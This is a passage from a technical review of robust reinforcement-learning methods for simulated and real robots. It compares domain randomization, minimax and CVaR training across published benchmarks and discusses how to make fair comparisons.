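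The benchmark also shows that fitting a distribution does not guarantee a useful width. DROID's distributions became so narrow that training on them was almost the same as training on a single estimated model. SimOpt's objective also favours narrow distributions, because the expected difference is smallest when all the probability is on the best-matching ξ. Only the limit on each update and the small number of rounds keep the distribution wide. DROPO estimates a variance, but its performance depended heavily on a regularisation setting that had to be tuned over several runs. Data from one machine can show where to centre the distribution, but they are less useful for deciding how wide it should be to allow for physics that the simulator lacks.

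Designers also have to choose the range of values that such a method can search. *BayRnTune* (2023), which extends BayRn with fine-tuning, lists preset ranges for every task, including 0 to 10 for the mass of each part of the hopper and 0.5 to 1.25 for the friction of a puck.

A more recent method, *PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), estimates an object's mass, friction and bounciness from a few random pushes by matching simulated images to camera images. It then trains a policy on models with parameters sampled near those estimates. On a real robot, the policies succeeded in 75% of pushing trials and 65% of flipping trials. Li and colleagues argue that sampling uniformly from wide ranges covers far more variation than the real world contains, which makes learning harder and policies more conservative.

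### Robustness to what training never varied

A policy can also become robust to errors outside its training distribution. EPOpt's hopper, trained with a single torso mass, was robust to changes in that mass. The linear example shows why this can happen and why it can fail. Suppose a is 1.05, but the real machine has either a weaker input than the simulator or a delay that makes the controller act on an old measurement. None of the three designs below accounted for either problem.

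| Design | Gain | Weakest input with a stable loop | Longest delay with a stable loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a = 1.05 alone | 0.106 | 47% of modelled strength | 11 steps |
| Average case, a from 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.252 | 20% | 5 steps |
| Minimax, a from 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.369 | 14% | 3 steps |

Varying *a* during training raises the controller's gain, which also compensates for a weak input. But a higher gain makes the controller react more strongly to outdated measurements, so the loop tolerates less delay. Training on one variation improves robustness to another when both require the same change in the controller, and can reduce it when they require opposite changes.

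Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, report a case of carry-over in a very different setting: language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. They tested four kinds of disturbance, each of which included several variants:

- typing errors and rewording in requests or tool descriptions,
- duplicate or similar tools,
- misleading names and descriptions, and
- errors while a tool is running, such as a timeout on the first call.

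They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on examples of the first three kinds, and deliberately left out runtime errors. They compared it with a model trained by the same method on undisturbed examples. The gap in the table is the loss of accuracy caused by runtime errors.

| Model | Accuracy without disturbances | Accuracy with runtime errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
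| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Trained on undisturbed examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Trained on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Training on disturbed examples reduced the gap by 27% compared with training on undisturbed ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model being more likely to try again after an error. Cases in which it made no second call fell from 380 to about 240. Some of the extra attempts failed, so cases in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462, but total failures fell from 808 to 702.

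However, the original model's gap was already 23.7 points. Ordinary training had made the model worse at handling runtime errors, and more than half of the 8.9-point accuracy advantage from disturbed examples came from avoiding that loss. The 95% intervals on the gaps are about ±7 points, so the remaining improvement over the original model is uncertain.

A second experiment measured the effect of leaving a disturbance out of training. Training on only the first two kinds raised accuracy on misleading names and descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including the third kind in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%, nearly three times the improvement.

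## What do direct comparisons of the training methods show?

Researchers who introduce a training method usually choose the tasks and rival methods for its first tests. Larger comparisons from 2022, 2024 and 2026 ran several methods on the same simulated robots. In 2022 and 2024, domain randomization usually had the best average return, and the minimax method M2TD3 usually had the best worst-case return. The 2026 comparison is much broader but leaves out M2TD3. None of the three includes CVaR training over a family of models, the kind EPOpt uses.

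### What a fair comparison needs

To compare objectives, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Each method needs the same parameter ranges, the same number of simulated steps and the same base learner (the reinforcement-learning algorithm it builds on). Either all the policies should have memory or none should. They also need to train each method several times from different random seeds, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another.

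Each method needs to be scored on both its average and its lowest return over a stated set of test models. Using only one score favours whichever method optimises it.

The lowest return is harder to measure. Tanabe and colleagues, who developed M2TD3, tested ten equally spaced values of each uncertain parameter, so three parameters gave 1,000 models. The lowest expected return on a finite grid like this is only an upper bound on the lowest in the whole family, which may be much lower. Neighboring grid values are a ninth of the range apart, so a block of failing models slightly narrower than that in all three parameters, making up about 0.14% of the family, can lie entirely between the grid points.

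Noise has the opposite effect. Each score on the grid was an average of 30 runs. If all 1,000 models had the same expected return, the lowest of the 1,000 averages would typically fall below that return by about 0.6 times the standard deviation of a single run. Researchers can remove this bias by running the policy again on the model with the lowest average and reporting only the new runs.

It also matters whether researchers average over policies before or after finding the lowest return. Suppose one training run produces a policy that gets a return of 0 with a light torso and 3,000 with a heavy one, and another run produces the reverse. Each policy has a worst case of 0. If researchers average the two policies' returns on each model before finding the lowest, they get 1,500, which is not the worst case of either policy. Tanabe and colleagues avoided this by finding each policy's lowest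 return and then averaging over ten policies.

### Minimax and average-case training on 19 tasks

A comparison of M2TD3 with domain randomization used 19 tasks based on six simulated robots, and each task had one to three uncertain masses or friction values. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return in 13 tasks, and domain randomization had a higher average return in 13. Many of the differences were small. In worst-case return, seven of M2TD3's 13 leads and one of domain randomization's six were more than twice the combined standard error.

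The trade-off between worst-case and average return varied widely across tasks. When the masses of the four-legged ant's torso and one leg were uncertain, M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 4,130, compared with 1,640 for domain randomization, but its average return was 14% lower. That is a good trade-off for a designer who worries about failures. On the half-cheetah with three uncertain parameters, M2TD3's average was 32% lower, and its worst-case return was 930, compared with 1,090 for domain randomization. On the pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, M2TD3 did better on both measures.

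Each method lost on its own objective in six of the 19 tasks. Apart from noise, such losses shouldn't occur if training finds the best policy for its objective, because domain randomization would then always have the higher average and M2TD3 the higher worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is generally less stable than optimising an average.

A softer version of M2TD3 trains on a weighted average over its guesses at the worst model, instead of only the guess with the lowest estimated return. It is the closest thing to a compromise such as CVaR in the three comparisons. Its worst-case return was higher than domain randomization's in 15 tasks. It beat the original M2TD3 on worst-case return in nine tasks and on average return in nine, so softening the objective made little difference overall.

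### The range and the learner can matter more than the objective

Two of the 19 tasks were the same as others except for a narrower range of friction. The table shows worst-case returns for each range, including those of a policy trained with TD3, the base learner, at a single standard friction value.

| Robot | Range of friction | Single model | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
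| Half-cheetah | 0.1 to 3 | 30 | 6,760 | 5,270 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1 to 4 | −340 | 3,190 | 3,140 |
| Hopper | 0.1 to 2 | 2,840 | 3,420 | 2,880 |
| Hopper | 0.1 to 3 | 400 | 528 | 621 |

Raising the hopper's upper friction limit from 2 to 3 reduced the worst-case return by more than three quarters for every method. The methods differed much less within each hopper row. On the half-cheetah, both methods that trained with varied friction did far better than the single-model policy. On the narrower range, a hopper that had never trained with varied friction did about as well as M2TD3, so that task is a weak test of robustness. On the wider range, each of the three policies failed on at least one model. M2TD3 and domain randomization also swapped order between the two ranges, so a researcher could get either ranking by choosing the limit.

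The base learner had a similar influence. Tanabe and colleagues also ran their minimax method on DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 improves on. Switching from TD3 to DDPG lowered the method's worst-case return in 18 of the 19 tasks. It then beat domain randomization, which still used TD3, in only seven tasks, down from 13. Average-case training with the better learner therefore beat minimax training with the weaker one in most tasks, even on worst-case return.

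This matters for their results on RARL, which normally trains against an adversary that applies forces. They let the adversary choose the simulator parameters instead, and ran RARL on DDPG. RARL had a lower worst-case return than domain randomization in 18 tasks, but the two methods used different learners. Comparing RARL with the minimax method on DDPG is fairer because both use the same learner. The minimax method had a higher worst-case return in all 19 tasks, so RARL's poor results can't be due to the learner alone.

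Even when M2TD3 and domain randomization both used TD3, only M2TD3's critic received the simulator parameters. Peng and colleagues gave their value function this information to reduce noise, so some of M2TD3's advantage might come from its better-informed critic. The published tables can't separate that from the effect of the objective.

### A second group repeats the test

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, ran M2TD3, domain randomization and RARL on five of the same robots, with three uncertain parameters each. All three methods used TD3 and trained for five million steps, with ten seeds. The table lists the worst-case return, then the average return. The humanoid's scores are larger because its task uses a different reward.

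| Robot | TD3, single model | Domain randomization | RARL | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 960 / 4,651 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
| Half-cheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | −212 / 207 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 170 / 276 | 274 / 1,193 |
| Humanoid standing up | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 360 / 2,493 | 2,214 / 4,311 |

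Domain randomization had the best average performance on all five robots, and M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance on four. For every robot, the two methods ranked in the same order on worst-case performance as in the 2022 tests. Because they agree, the two sets of results are more convincing together than either is alone, although both groups used the same M2TD3 code.

The scores themselves agreed less well. M2TD3's worst-case return on the ant was 100 in the 2022 tests and 2,323 in these, with the same parameter ranges and number of training steps. Different simulator versions or test grids might explain the gap. Researchers can't safely compare scores from different papers.

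There was also stronger evidence for domain randomization's advantage in average return than for M2TD3's advantage in worst-case return. Domain randomization's lead was more than twice the combined standard error for the ant, half-cheetah and hopper, while M2TD3's lead exceeded that threshold only for the ant. The humanoid's worst-case returns varied so much between seeds that ten training runs give little evidence of which method is better.

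In the worst case, RARL did worse than domain randomization on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, but better on the ant and humanoid. Its average return was lower than ordinary TD3's on three of the five robots. On the half-cheetah, RARL averaged 207 and TD3 averaged 2,351. Zouitine and colleagues comment that robust methods can produce policies of little practical use. The training curves suggest that RARL may also have needed more time, because it stabilised on the walker only near the end of the five million steps.

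The hopper scores need particular caution. Ordinary TD3 trained with a torso mass of 3.53, but the test masses ran from 0.1 to 3.0, so this baseline was never tested at its training mass. No method scored above 274 on the worst model, while a hopper trained and tested on the standard model in the 2022 experiments returned about 3,000. Scores of 245 and 274 are therefore both failures. Perhaps no policy can succeed on that model, in which case a designer can learn almost nothing from the worst-case score.

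On the half-cheetah, domain randomization did slightly better even in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is naturally well balanced and has little need for cautious training. That can only be part of the explanation, because the domain-randomization policy's return on the worst model was still nearly two thirds below its average.

The same study also tested NR-MDP, whose adversary alters the policy's actions instead of the robot's physical parameters. On the half-cheetah, the NR-MDP policy returned 10,990 against the adversary it trained with. Across the grid of masses and friction values, its average return was 1,389 and its lowest was −819. The NR-MDP policies had a lower worst-case return than ordinary TD3 on all five robots. A high score against the training adversary is therefore poor evidence of robustness to other changes.

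### A broader benchmark in 2026

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions, with five seeds and 20 runs per condition. For a walking robot, the mildest conditions changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Other tasks included reaching, steering through a maze and driving. The researchers rescaled each task's returns so that 0 is roughly a random policy's score and 100 is a good reference score. On the hopper, one point is about 33 units of return.

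The 14 robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more on average than the six standard ones under the mildest changes. Scores fell in both groups as the changes grew, and the robust algorithms' lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, under the most severe changes, where a designer would most need it.

However, these figures provide little evidence about average-case and worst-case training. Eight of the robust algorithms and four of the standard ones are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded runs instead of training in the simulator. Only three of the 20 algorithms train on deliberately altered dynamics in the simulator: domain randomization with SAC, and two versions of RARL.

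A difference between group averages also includes differences between base learners. For example, a group of offline methods that learn a model to generate possible futures scored 9.8 points above the average of the standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9) above the base learner they all share. About three quarters of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from the base learner.

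The methods that alter the simulator improved on their own base learners by 6.6 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 9.6. The comparison is fairly clean because each method trained for as many steps as its base learner. It shows that training on altered dynamics helps, but the figure combines domain randomization with RARL, so we can't tell which of the two helps more.

### Which method led on which disturbance

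In a separate test on the hopper, Chen and colleagues applied one kind of disturbance at a time. The changes to the dynamics included

- motors at 80% of their normal strength throughout the run,
- motors that weakened gradually over 1,000 steps,
- motor strength that rose and fell every 500 steps, and
- sideways pushes of 60 newtons on the torso.

Domain randomization with SAC scored highest on these changes among the online methods (those that use the simulator). It also scored highest when the robot's actions took effect late, which is another case of robustness carrying over to something that wasn't varied in training. Training had varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength.

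The result is encouraging for domain randomization because many of the tests lay outside its training ranges, which extended only 10% either side of the standard values. But the result comes from one robot and may be partly due to SAC. Chen and colleagues found that methods like SAC, which reuse old data, generally scored higher on the walking and running tasks than methods like PPO. The two versions of RARL used PPO and TRPO, which don't reuse old data in this way.

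A different method, ATLA-SA, performed best with noisy observations and altered actions, and Chen and colleagues call it the strongest online method overall. It trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations. Unlike the other methods, it also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, and it trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO and one million for domain randomization with SAC. The longer training follows its developers' original settings, but with these differences the comparison can't show how much of ATLA-SA's success comes from adversarial training.

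Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances, using ranges from two robotics projects. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they took most of the ranges from Peng and colleagues' experiment. ATLA-SA and the strongest offline method both fell below half of their normal scores. On the hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a delayed action can make a balancing robot fall. Unfortunately, this test did not include domain randomization, which Peng and colleagues had used successfully with much the same variations.

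Another limitation of *RobustRLlib*, shared by many smaller studies, is that its main scores are averages over conditions rather than the lowest score in any condition. A minimax method could improve worst-case performance, as intended, without raising these averages.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, 2025) reports significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms. The benchmark disturbs a robot's observations, actions and rewards as well as its dynamics, so it is more useful for testing algorithms against varied disturbances than for comparing training objectives over a single family of models.

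### When a high return hides a broken limit

*RobustRLlib* includes two more realistic simulated tasks, in which all five methods used PPO and trained for the same number of steps. In one, a Franka robot arm opens a drawer. The arm should also keep its joints away from their limits, and each run has a budget for violations. The tests used 14 conditions outside the reference ranges for training, such as a much heavier cabinet or a longer delay.

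SPiDR adds a safety penalty where simulated models disagree. Both SPiDR and domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs, but SPiDR stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of runs, while domain randomization never did.

The result shows clearly that a success rate can hide unsafe behaviour, but it is a less fair comparison of the training methods. The domain-randomization policy had no limit on joint violations during training, so training did not discourage them. In the original SPiDR experiments, As and colleagues gave both methods the same limit, which makes those experiments better evidence for the extra penalty. SPiDR still exceeded the budget in 16% of runs, which is unsurprising because its constraint applies to the average safety cost and not to every run. The figures come from three training seeds.

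In the other task, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to walk. The two policies with the highest returns under unfamiliar conditions stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the runs with delayed actions, so a designer who looked only at the return would again have picked a policy that usually fell in those runs.

### CVaR training is missing

*RobustRLlib* mentions EPOpt in its review of earlier work but does not test it. The 2022 and 2024 comparisons also left out CVaR training. The closest method in *RobustRLlib* is RAMU, which gives more weight to unfavourable next states when it estimates the reward and the safety cost. RAMU creates these next states by altering a single model's outcomes, so it does not train on the worst fraction of a family. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the drawer and the humanoid.

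No comparison here tests average-case, CVaR and minimax training with the same learner and the same parameter ranges. EPOpt's hopper experiment compared different values of ε but included no minimax policy, and the tests of M2TD3 included no CVaR policy. In the linear example, where *a* ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, CVaR gave most of the minimax design's protection while reducing average performance about half as much. The benchmark experiments provide no evidence for or against a similar tradeoff in neural-network policies.

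### Choosing one policy to deploy

Most of the scores above are averages over several training runs, but a designer usually deploys one policy. A method that varies a lot between runs may therefore be more useful than its average suggests, if the designer can recognise the good runs.

The 2024 results give a rough idea of the effect. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the walker, choosing the policy with the best worst-case return would increase M2TD3's lead over domain randomization from about 900 to about 1,750. For the humanoid, M2TD3 has the higher mean, but domain randomization varies more between seeds, so its best policy would have the higher worst-case return, about 111,000 compared with 109,000 for M2TD3. Ten runs are too few to check the assumption of normality, so these figures are only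 illustrations.

A designer can also combine two objectives by training ten policies for average return and deploying the one with the best worst-case return. This needs no minimax algorithm, but the deployed policy is only as robust as the best of the ten happens to be.

The designer should choose the policy on one set of test runs and measure its performance on another. The highest of ten noisy scores is partly luck, so the score used to choose the policy would exaggerate its quality. Published studies differ in which policies they test. Chen and colleagues tested the final policy from each run of nearly every method, which estimates what a typical training run produces. Hamed and colleagues tested only the policy that had done best in training, which is closer to what a designer would deploy.

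### Simulated rankings and real robots

All of these benchmark scores come from simulation. *RobustRLlib* draws on hardware once, in a test of a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Chen and colleagues measured the delay and command noise on the real robot and placed both at the second of four severity levels. Such measurements show which part of a test range matters in practice, but this test used only one model and did not compare training methods.

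The real-robot experiments by Peng and colleagues and by As and colleagues compared only policies trained for a high average return, so neither shows how a minimax or CVaR policy would have performed on the same robot.

A ranking from simulation can't reliably replace a comparison on hardware. Two of OpenAI's policies for the robot hand did about equally well in simulation, but one had about five times as many successes as the other on the real hand. A hardware comparison would need far more trials than usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 trials of each policy, whereas Peng and colleagues ran between 10 and 28.
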